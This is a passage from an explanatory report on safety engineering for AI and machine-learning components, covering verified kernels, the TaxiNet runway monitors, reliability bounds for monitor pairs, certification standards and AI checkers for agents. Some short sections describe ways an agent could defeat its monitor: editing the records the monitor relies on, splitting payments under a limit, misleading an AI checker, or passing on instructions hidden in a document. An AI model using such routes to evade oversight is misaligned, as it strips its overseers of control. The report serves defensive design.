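In October the Commission asked both companies for information. Stanciuc writes that it wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts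 research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, though some lawyers doubt that the law covers such cases.

### Kernels with a mathematical proof

One response to an agent that can search for flaws in a kernel is to prove that the kernel has none. In 2009 Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines, behaves exactly as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops one partition from changing another's data without permission, and that on some processors the compiled program matches the C code.

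A US military research programme tried seL4 on an unmanned helicopter in the mid-2010s. The engineers gave a team of attackers full control of a partition that ran Linux and handled the camera. The attackers could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. This is better evidence that partitioning can confine an agent than its record in airliners, because the attackers were trying to escape.

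The proofs assume that the processor works as documented. Rushby cites a count of 102 bugs reported by 1995 in versions of one Intel processor family. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many processors read protected memory even if the kernel's code was correct. The main seL4 proofs also leave out timing, so they do not show that a program gets its time slot or that it cannot signal another program by varying how long it takes.

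Engineers still have to decide what each partition may do. If they connect an agent to the internet by mistake, a verified kernel will maintain that connection, and it will deliver a harmful email as reliably as a useful one. This would remain true even if proofs became easier to produce. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which suggests that engineers could soon verify much more than a small kernel.

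Verified isolation is most useful for an agent whose job needs only narrow channels. The invoice agent described earlier could run in a partition that receives one invoice at a time and returns a supplier number, a date and an amount. It would need no access to the internet or the payment system. Even if a criminal hid instructions in an invoice, the worst the agent could do is return three wrong values, which the company could check before it paid.

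## A neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft under a monitor

A partition stops a faulty program from disturbing others, but it still delivers any dangerous command the program is allowed to send. To block such commands, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the program's behaviour in operation and intervenes when the program breaks a stated limit. Researchers at Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, built such monitors around TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway without a pilot.

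### What TaxiNet does

A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. A neural network called TaxiNet uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into steering commands. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version with 24 layers. A similar taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has more than two million adjustable parameters, too many for anyone to review one by one.

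Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested an early version of the taxiing system in a flight simulator, without any monitors (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). They varied the time of day, the weather and the starting position, which could be up to 8 metres off the line. In each 30-second run, the aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there.

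| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

The original network did badly in the dim light of early morning and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. The aircraft also veered off the runway at a junction with another runway, where the usual markings were missing. When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, it passed all the tests it had failed, so the network's estimates had caused every failure. Retraining fixed the problems with light and clouds but not the one at the junction.

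The starting positions were harder than most that an aircraft would encounter in service, so the rates in the table are not realistic accident rates. But even with the best version of the network, the aircraft would need a separate safeguard.

### The monitors around it

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the Collins design. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line without using the network, and a fourth checks whether the network's input resembles its training data.

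| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity readings from satellite navigation | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Compares the camera image with the training data | To let the network resume after an intervention |

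The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared makes the position estimate wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30. The monitor therefore starts from the best recent GPS or vision estimate.

One program selects the monitor with the highest confidence. Another then issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct. The second program takes into account where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest if it braked. An aircraft travelling at 25 knots, pointing 5 degrees away from the line and braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs 41 metres to stop and drifts 3.6 metres sideways. At half that speed it needs 10 metres and drifts 0.9 metres. Slowing down leaves more room and gives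 the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. If the estimates don't improve, the aircraft can still stop on the runway.

The monitors' task is easier than the network's. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) distinguishes the taxiing system's functional objective of keeping tracking errors small from its safety objective of not running off the side of the runway. A monitor accurate only to a metre or two would be a poor guide for steering but might still be good enough to stop the aircraft in time.

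Cofer's team tested the monitors with deliberately badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. DARPA, the US military research agency, funded the work. Its *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the research teams also tried their methods on a small real aircraft, which stopped when they obscured the camera's view. Neither account gives the number of runs, or how often the monitors missed a danger or intervened unnecessarily. The tests show that the design can work, but not how often it fails.

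The vision monitor and the network could both go wrong at the runway junction, because they look for the same painted line and may use the same camera. The GPS monitor would still work there unless someone was jamming the signal.

### Older uses of the idea

Aircraft used monitors long before they used neural networks. ARP 4754A, the guidance on developing aircraft systems, describes "monitored architectures", in which other systems ignore a component's output once its monitor raises an alarm. As Rushby puts it, the monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function. Aircraft cope well with a loss of function because they carry spare systems.

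In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) recommend monitoring the safety of the whole system, such as whether each engine has fuel, because the written requirements for a single component may themselves be wrong. In 2005, an Airbus A340 lost engine power for lack of fuel, although a separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could warn when they fell too low. The flight warning computer was designed to ignore this warning unless both fuel-management computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

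A monitor that only raises an alarm is no use if the aircraft cannot do without the function being monitored. In 1998 Seto and colleagues described the Simplex architecture, in which a sophisticated controller normally runs the system and a simpler, thoroughly verified one takes over before the system reaches a state from which it cannot recover. Lui Sha, who applied the design to aerospace in 2001, described it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

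Simplex normally requires a proof in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Before each command, the software checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If not, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 fighters and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

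ASTM, a standards organisation, turned these ideas into an industry practice, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, and a recovery function takes control if it crosses the inner one. The gap between them must be wide enough to allow for everything from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery manoeuvre. Designers must also identify the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and the recovery function can deal with it, and keep the aircraft within those conditions.

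The monitor does not reduce the level of assurance the function needs. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that if a complex function would have had to meet Level A, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet Level A instead. These parts can be simple enough to do so. Developers can also improve a network after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which makes retraining less difficult.

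ASTM's main example is a system on the F-16 that prevents crashes into the ground. The unassured component is the pilot, who may lose consciousness or become disoriented. When a crash is imminent, an autopilot takes control, steers the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, which is better evidence for the method than the TaxiNet demonstration. Companies are now applying the method to AI. Logan (2025), for example, describes a project at the defence company Shield AI to build F3269-compliant monitors for its autonomous flight software.

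### Why a simple monitor is worth so much

Two complex programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot multiply their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby showed that they can multiply if one of the two is simple enough to be possibly perfect, meaning that it may contain no fault that could ever cause a safety failure. The pair fails only if the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect, so

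P(both fail) ≤ P(controller fails) × P(monitor is imperfect).

If the controller fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

The multiplication is valid because a monitor either contains a fault or does not, whatever the input, so a controller failure gives no evidence about whether the monitor is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby also make the cautious assumption that an imperfect monitor fails every time the controller does. Under this assumption, there is a 99% chance that the two never fail together and a 1% chance that the monitor is useless and they fail together once in 1,000 demands. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is the average of these two possibilities. Every aircraft in a fleet carries the same monitor, so if it is useless, the whole fleet is unprotected.

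The claim of perfection can be limited to one kind of failure. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply the result to a simple program that might never miss a deadline. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the result to a "quasi-perfect" program, whose probability of failure is too small to matter in practice.

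The bound also assumes that no single cause can make both channels fail at once. A shared sensor could, and so could a misunderstanding of what the system must do. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for such failures. In their example it is 1 in 100,000, the same as the product, so the total is about 2 in 100,000. The added probability soon dominates as the channels improve. If engineers made the controller ten times more reliable and cut the monitor's chance of being imperfect from 1% to 0.01%, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

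Hardware needs its own allowance, because a GPS receiver can give even a perfect program a false position. The recovery function must also work. The 1% is a judgement, since nobody has much experience estimating how likely a program is to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible after thorough analysis. If testing then reveals a single failure, the claim no longer holds and the engineers must replace the whole monitor.

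With a monitor that has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the best version of TaxiNet in the table would leave the runway in at most 6 of 100,000 such runs, and the original version in at most 91. These figures don't account for sensors or shared causes. The monitor reduces both figures by the same factor, so a better network still makes the combination of network and monitor safer.

### The cost of false alarms

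A monitor has to balance missed dangers against unnecessary interventions, since it could avoid missing any danger by ordering the aircraft to halt all the time. The rate of unnecessary interventions needs a separate calculation because the monitor can miss a danger only when one arises, but it can raise a false alarm at any moment. If it makes ten checks a second and one check in a million raises a false alarm, it will stop the aircraft unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of taxiing.

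An unnecessary shutdown at a chemical plant mostly costs money, but an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of another about to land. Cofer therefore lists avoiding unnecessary stops as a requirement, alongside staying on the runway. The SLOW command helps prevent such stops. ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate and set the inner limit to meet it. Moving that limit outwards reduces false alarms but leaves less time to recover.

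### What a monitor needs

The TaxiNet design depends on a limit that engineers can state, sensors that can check whether the aircraft is within it, time to react, and a safe state to go to. The table compares this design with two agents built on language models.

| Condition | TaxiNet | Agent that pays suppliers | Agent that writes market reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit that engineers can state | Stay on the runway | No payment above £5,000 or to an unknown account | No precise rule for "misleading" |
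| Sensors that can check it | GPS, camera, accelerometers | The payment request and the supplier records | Only some facts are easy to look up |
| Time to react | Seconds | Software can hold the payment | An editor can hold the report |
| A safe state | Stopped, if the runway is clear | Payment not sent | Report not sent |

An agent's actions allow more time for checking than an aircraft's, because software can hold each payment until the check is complete, whereas an aircraft at 25 knots covers 13 metres every second. But checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over many actions. An agent could make a hundred payments of £4,900 without breaking the limit in the table, so the company would also need a limit on the daily total.

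The monitor's inputs are a more serious problem. ASTM allows monitors to use only data that the system has validated, and TaxiNet cannot change the GPS receiver's output. But an agent that can edit the supplier records could add an account and then pay it without the monitor detecting a problem. The company therefore has to prevent the agent from editing the records the monitor relies on.

If no independent sensor exists, designers may have the network estimate its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that does this as it locates the runway, so that other software can detect faults. Such estimates are useful, but they come from the same training as the answers, and a network can report low uncertainty for a wrong answer when an image is unfamiliar.

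Withholding an action is not always safe either. A late payment does little harm, but an agent repairing a hospital's computer network may do more damage by stopping than by continuing. The report-writing agent has a safe state and plenty of time, but it cannot have a monitor like TaxiNet's because nobody can write the rule that the monitor would enforce.

### Work that ordinary software can check

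For some tasks, conventional software can check an AI system's answer completely. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. An AI system may need enormous computing power to find the proof, but a small program can check each step against fixed rules. The checker will reject any invalid step, regardless of how the AI system found the proof, unless the checker itself is faulty. This arrangement is close to Littlewood and Rushby's ideal of a complex channel paired with a possibly perfect one.

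The checker cannot check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted. If an engineer asks for a proof that two aircraft never collide, but the formal statement omits the case where both are turning, the proof can be valid and the aircraft can still collide. The shared-cause term in the formula covers this kind of mistake, so people still have to read the statement carefully, even if they never read the proof.

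Timetables and delivery routes are also hard to produce, but a short program can confirm that no train is in two places at once or that no lorry is overloaded. Tests of computer code give weaker evidence, because they cover only some inputs.

### When the checker is another AI

Bloomfield and Rushby want external checks on every AI component, including those in open-ended work. They argue that training a language model to suppress harmful outputs is bound to be imperfect because the model has huge numbers of defects, each rare. They conclude that nobody can assure such a system without some form of external check. They want developers to "stop trying to align AI models", meaning to stop relying on training to give models acceptable goals and behaviour, and to engineer safe systems around them instead.

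They accept that the checker will often have to be another AI system, because conventional software cannot judge most of the work. This weakens the argument considerably, because a large model is certain to make some mistakes. The checker's probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the formula shows no gain in reliability over the agent alone. Claiming a gain would require measuring how often the checker misses the agent's failures, and related models tend to make the same mistakes.

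That measurement takes a lot of testing. Suppose an agent fails in one task in 1,000, and its developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the checker misses at most 1% of those failures. The checker would have to catch about 300 failures in a row, which means running about 300,000 tasks. The developer would also need another way to find the failures, because the checker can't be used to count the ones it misses. Planting artificial failures would save time, but they may be easier to spot than real ones.

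An AI checker also has to read what the agent writes, so the agent could mislead it with a plausible explanation or pass on instructions that an outsider had hidden in a document. The GPS monitor has no comparable weakness, because TaxiNet cannot send it explanations or instructions.

Bloomfield and Rushby recognise part of the problem and call for AI checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Checking can be easier than doing, so the objection that a company would simply give a more reliable model the original job is not decisive. A model that could not write a good contract might still notice that one contains the wrong customer's address. But developers would have to demonstrate the checker's advantage for each kind of task, and this would be hardest for the most capable agents, whose mistakes may be too subtle for any other model to recognise.

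Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to stop trying to align models is harder to defend. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, halving the controller's failure rate lowers the bound as much as halving the chance that the monitor is imperfect. ASTM likewise tells designers not to use a monitor as a substitute for a good design of the complex function. When the checker is a language model, its developer also has to train it to report its findings honestly, so the developer still has to align a model, which Bloomfield and Rushby hoped to avoid.

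A system can cause harm without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a research assistant that helps someone make a biological weapon. Its answer may be correct, so a checker that looked only for errors would approve it. The developer needs a separate rule about which requests to refuse, and applying that rule also takes judgement that conventional software lacks.

A developer can make an AI checker more dependable by asking it a narrower question. For example, staff can measure how often the checker is wrong about whether an email contains a customer's bank details, because that question has an agreed answer, unlike the question of whether the email is harmful. Each narrow question covers only one way of causing harm, so the developer has to think of the others in advance.

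## The first safety standards for machine learning

An outside check can limit the harm a learned component does, but engineers also need evidence about the component itself. Committees in several industries have been working out what this evidence should be for machine learning, in which training sets a program's behaviour. They have mostly kept the older hazard analysis and added requirements for data, performance and monitoring.

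### Sorting uses and technologies

The most general document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but imposes no requirements. India adopted the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its main tool is a grid. One side of the grid is the usage level, which depends on the AI's role:

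| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety equipment, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety equipment, but unable to make decisions automatically (for example, diagnostics) |
| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the safety equipment; in B1 the resulting function can make decisions automatically, in B2 it cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
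| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation that it cannot affect it |

The other side is the technology class. Engineers can use existing safety standards to develop and review class I technology, such as a simple formula whose numbers they can check. For class II, existing standards cover part of the work and engineers can find additional methods for the rest. For class III, engineers cannot find methods to fill the gaps that existing standards leave.

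At levels A to C, developers can apply existing standards to class I technology, but class II needs additional requirements. The committee knew of no suitable methods for class III in 2024. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because the separation protects the safety function. Level D is the only level at which a system may keep learning during operation.

Three systems would fit into the grid as follows:

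| System | Usage level | Class | What applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small network that shuts down the chemical reactor | A1 | II | Existing standards and additional evidence |
| A network that controls the reactor in normal operation | C | II | The same, because its mistakes create demands on the shutdown function |
| A language model that writes shift reports on an isolated computer | D | III | Existing standards, mainly to show that the isolation works |

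The third placement holds only if nobody uses the reports to make safety decisions. If the company let the same model operate the valves that protect the vessel, the model would be class III technology at level A1, and TR 5469 has no method for that combination. One product can also contain technology of several classes. The C++ code that does a network's arithmetic is usually class I, while the trained model is class II or III.

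The line between classes II and III is a matter of judgement. A network belongs in class II if suitable additional methods exist, but there is no threshold for deciding whether they do, and the developer has an interest in the answer. The grid also leaves out the safety integrity level. A network that may fail once in ten demands can share a cell with one that may fail once in 10,000, although the second needs a thousand times as many tests.

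### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and the IEC are developing TR 5469 into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements to use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance and Part 3 examples. Like TR 5469, the series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together and will also consider how security threats can affect safety.

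ISO/IEC registered Part 1 of TS 22440 as a project in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC, the voting and comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change substantially. TS 22440 is presumably the separate ISO/IEC document that the draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on for class II technology, so delays to one could make the other less useful.

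### Road vehicles

Car manufacturers may need three documents for one function. ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera that cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published at the end of 2024, adds guidance for AI.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain how two standards would apply to a system that brakes for pedestrians. ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the trained network. ISO 26262 would cover the complete braking function and ordinary code, including the code that prepares camera images for the network. If the network cannot meet its requirements, engineers have to change the system around it, for example by adding another kind of sensor or restricting where the car may use the function.

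Skoglund and colleagues' own example is a network that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A simple monitor therefore checks the voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. Engineers can assign the strictest requirements to the monitor, but only if it catches every dangerous failure. They went through the standard failure modes of sensors and found several that the network had to address, such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value. The network therefore kept some safety requirements, which is likely to be common when a monitor has less information than the component it checks.

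### Aviation

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, began with guidance. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the second issue of the agency's concept paper on machine learning to 6 March 2024. The concept paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not AI that acts alone.

In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed rules for AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the subjects. The proposal, which EASA describes as a response to the EU's AI Act, sets out a general framework. Bailey reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

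Manufacturers also need detailed guidelines comparable to DO-178. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both publish aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write them. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the committee's document, named both ARP6983 and ED-324, as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The document is late. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee, reports that a first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. At that time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

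The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples with known correct answers. The network must stop learning before it enters service, since otherwise the version in the aircraft would soon differ from the one engineers tested. The draft also leaves out security and human factors. Developers cannot use it for a component that the hazard analysis puts above design assurance level C, the level for failures that cause discomfort or possibly injuries.

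### A sign detector, from hazard to test data

EASA's guidance does not explain how to derive a network's performance target from a tolerable failure rate. Pai (2025) works through an example in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A camera films the way ahead of a taxiing aircraft, and a network checks the video for "No Entry" signs so that the system can warn the pilots before they enter a prohibited area. The pilots are expected to see the signs themselves, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, with a tolerable rate of one in 1,000 flight hours.

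The developers begin by describing the operating conditions, which the industry calls the operational design domain. For this network, the description would include the light, the weather and the distance to the sign, with an estimate of how often each combination occurs. Pai argues that it should also cover abnormal inputs. Speed limits the time available. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 66 metres to stop. The camera has to detect the sign from 85 metres, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for the system to make a decision based on 12 images.

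The data requirements follow from the hazards and the operating conditions. TR 5469 has four criteria for test data. The data must cover every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis. It must also include all reasonable variations of each situation, such as a faded sign or a sign in low sun, and enough different examples of each. Finally, the network's output must stay the same when an image changes in ways a person would consider unimportant.

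Next comes the performance target. Pai takes from an earlier safety analysis a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the system misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, then

P(sign missed) = sum over k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ,

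where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. A p of 0.124 just meets the limit. Pai sets a slightly stricter requirement of 0.1, for which the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000. A network that overlooks the sign in a tenth of all images therefore appears to be good enough.

The network must achieve this on images it has never seen, an ability known as generalisation. To find out how many new images a test needs, Pai uses a standard inequality:

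n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured miss rate and the true one, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of a larger difference. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to one in 1,000. The test then needs 26,393 independent images.

The weak point is the assumption that the network's errors on different images are independent. Twelve pictures of one sign, taken within a second or so, are nearly identical, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the others. In the extreme case, the network finds a given sign in all 12 images or in none. If it misses a tenth of the images, it then also misses a tenth of the signs, which is 500 times the limit.

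Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and assumes independence only to set the requirements, not to check whether a network meets them. This is a reasonable defence because the limit of one missed sign in 5,000 remains a requirement in its own right, but developers then have to test it directly. By the rule for failure-free tests, they would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss to be 95% confident that a network meets the limit. The 26,393 images would also have to come from different approaches, so a few hours of video would not be enough. Even this evidence would be incomplete, because the example leaves out false alarms and assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like the sign.

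After approval, the miss rate can rise even if the network doesn't change, because airports might install brighter signs or an airline might fit a new camera. TR 5469 calls such a change in the inputs "data drift". It recommends that developers look for possible causes of drift during the risk analysis, collect data on failures in service, and plan from the start how they will assess an updated network.

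### What replaces traceability to code

For the most critical conventional software, an assessor can trace each requirement to particular lines of code. The slides from SAE International & EUROCAE list the loss of this link in machine learning as one of the main gaps in current certification methods. The new documents instead link a hazard to a requirement, the requirement to a category of data, and that category to the network's results on it.

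| | Written code | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the detailed behaviour | Low-level requirements, which programmers turn into code | Training examples and the measure of success |
| Where a requirement leads | Lines of code and their tests | A category of data and the test results for it |
| How assessors look for unintended behaviour | They look for code that no requirement explains | They search for inputs that cause failures |
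| What to re-check after a correction | The changed code and anything it affects | Every category of data |

The last row follows from a problem that TR 5469 describes. Developers who add training images to deal with one risk may weaken the network's protection against another. For example, extra pictures of faded signs could make the detector worse in low sun. Written safety measures, by contrast, are usually separate enough for engineers to test one at a time.

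Even the requirement at the top of the chain can be hard to write. TR 5469 gives the example of a network that must detect all pedestrians on the road. The developers may not have thought of everyone this includes, such as a person in a wheelchair. Some older standards for detecting people near machines avoid the problem by specifying measurable quantities, such as how many pixels must return a given value. This makes the requirement testable, but somebody still has to show that the measurement identifies people.

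The new chain is weaker than the old one. An assessor can read code to see why a program will obey a rule in situations that nobody tested, but a good result on a category of images shows only that the network did well on those images and will probably do well on similar ones.

### A method for reinforcement learning

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for assembling this kind of evidence into a safety case. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage contributes part of the argument, and developers go back to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem.

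AMLAS was designed for supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. It has no fixed set of examples to inspect, because the situations it encounters depend on its actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the method into AMLAS-RL. At the data stage, the developers write a plan for training and another for their own tests. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers do not see.

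Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a destination before its energy runs out. It should spend little time in eight unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. Its reward rises as it gets closer to the destination and falls if it enters a zone or hits the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random tests | Verifiers' 500 random tests | Verifiers' 250 tests starting near the obstacle |
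|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that end in a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both sets of random tests, but the separate team's targeted tests showed that it failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. The verifiers also built a simplified mathematical model from 5,000 runs and checked it with a program. That check gave results close to those of the random tests and did not reveal the weakness.

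A result of 60.2% in 1,000 tests is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 63%, so it does not establish that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The 57.6% result for starts near the obstacle comes from only 250 tests, so it is even less certain and does not establish that the vehicle fails the requirement there. The vehicle was originally required not to stay in the unsafe zones longer than 20 steps, but the tests compared the average with this limit, so some missions could have far exceeded it. The printed formulas for the mathematical check also swap the codes for arrival and collision. Taken literally, they require at least 60% of missions to end in a collision. The reported results suggest that the verifiers used the right codes, but the error shows that formal specifications also need careful reading.

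Imrie and colleagues advised returning to the data stage and revising the plans. Because no policy passed verification, they could only describe what deployment would involve. They intend to try the method on a physical robot. The example shows that AMLAS-RL can help a team reject an inadequate policy, but not that it leads to a safe one. The limit of one collision in ten missions is also far above what a safety standard would normally allow.

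### The highest integrity levels

None of the documents described here justifies relying on a learned component alone at the highest integrity levels. In its slides, the aviation committee defends the limit at level C as a guard against "novelty uncertainties" and describes its approach as incremental and cautious. TR 5469 has no such limit, but it states that testing a complex network gives a statistical estimate of its error rate, not a hard upper bound. In the battery example, the strictest requirements apply to the monitor.

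Some engineers doubt that even modest claims have a sound basis. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from a British engineering institution, finds no generally agreed norms for good safety practice in AI. It recommends a precautionary approach where consequences could be severe and uncertainty is high. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research in the United States, also finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. On this view, the aviation committee is allowing networks at level C based on a development process with almost no track record. The committee's best answer is that a level C failure should not cause a crash, and that the industry needs experience at lower levels before it can judge the process.

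The limit can also be criticised for treating all networks alike. Networks that read camera images cannot be verified with proofs like those for the small collision-avoidance networks described earlier, yet both kinds would be restricted to level C. It would be reasonable to exempt networks that have been proved to satisfy a complete set of rules, although few useful networks would qualify at present.

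The committee's own principles show why a higher level would be difficult. According to the slides, a deployed model is software that is either correct or incorrect, but safety in machine learning is a matter of performance at set thresholds. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means meeting a statistical target. Tests with many copies or a good simulator could support the level C rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, but not the level A rate of 10⁻⁹.

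Developers may try to calculate such a figure instead. If the sign detector's 12 images were independent, a network that missed 2% of images would miss fewer than one sign in a billion. A team could measure the 2% with a few thousand images, but no feasible test could confirm independence at the level the claim requires.

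## General-purpose AI agents without a fixed function

The fuel network, the learned shutdown function and TaxiNet each have one function, a known environment and a list of things that could go wrong. An agent built on a large language model may write software and negotiate with a supplier on the same day, and its developer often does not know who will use it or for what. Functional safety starts from the effects of a particular failure in a particular place, and most of its calculations cannot be done without that information.

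### Eight steps, and who can take them

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps. The table applies these steps to an autopilot and to a company that sells a general-purpose model.

| Step | Autopilot | Developer of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Aircraft, weather, sensors, trained pilots | Customers choose the environment later |
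| 2. State what the system must do | Hold altitude within a given range | Only general aims, such as following instructions |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose drops without a command | Only harms that do not depend on the customer, such as help with weapons |
| 4. Set safety requirements | A tolerable failure rate; no single fault may cause a catastrophe | No hazard from which to derive a rate |
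| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | Engineers repeat steps 3 and 4 until they find no more gaps | Not possible without steps 1 to 4 |
| 6. Specify how the system works | A detailed design | Nobody can describe the learned behaviour in detail |
| 7. Build it and verify it | Reviews, analysis and tests | Mostly tests, which give low confidence |
| 8. Argue that the whole is safe | An assurance case for one aircraft | A case for a much narrower claim |

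A customer such as a hospital can take the first five steps because it knows its own wards and patients, but it cannot take steps 6 and 7 because it did not train the model and may not know when the developer changes it. The work is therefore split between the customer and the developer, and neither has all the information it needs.

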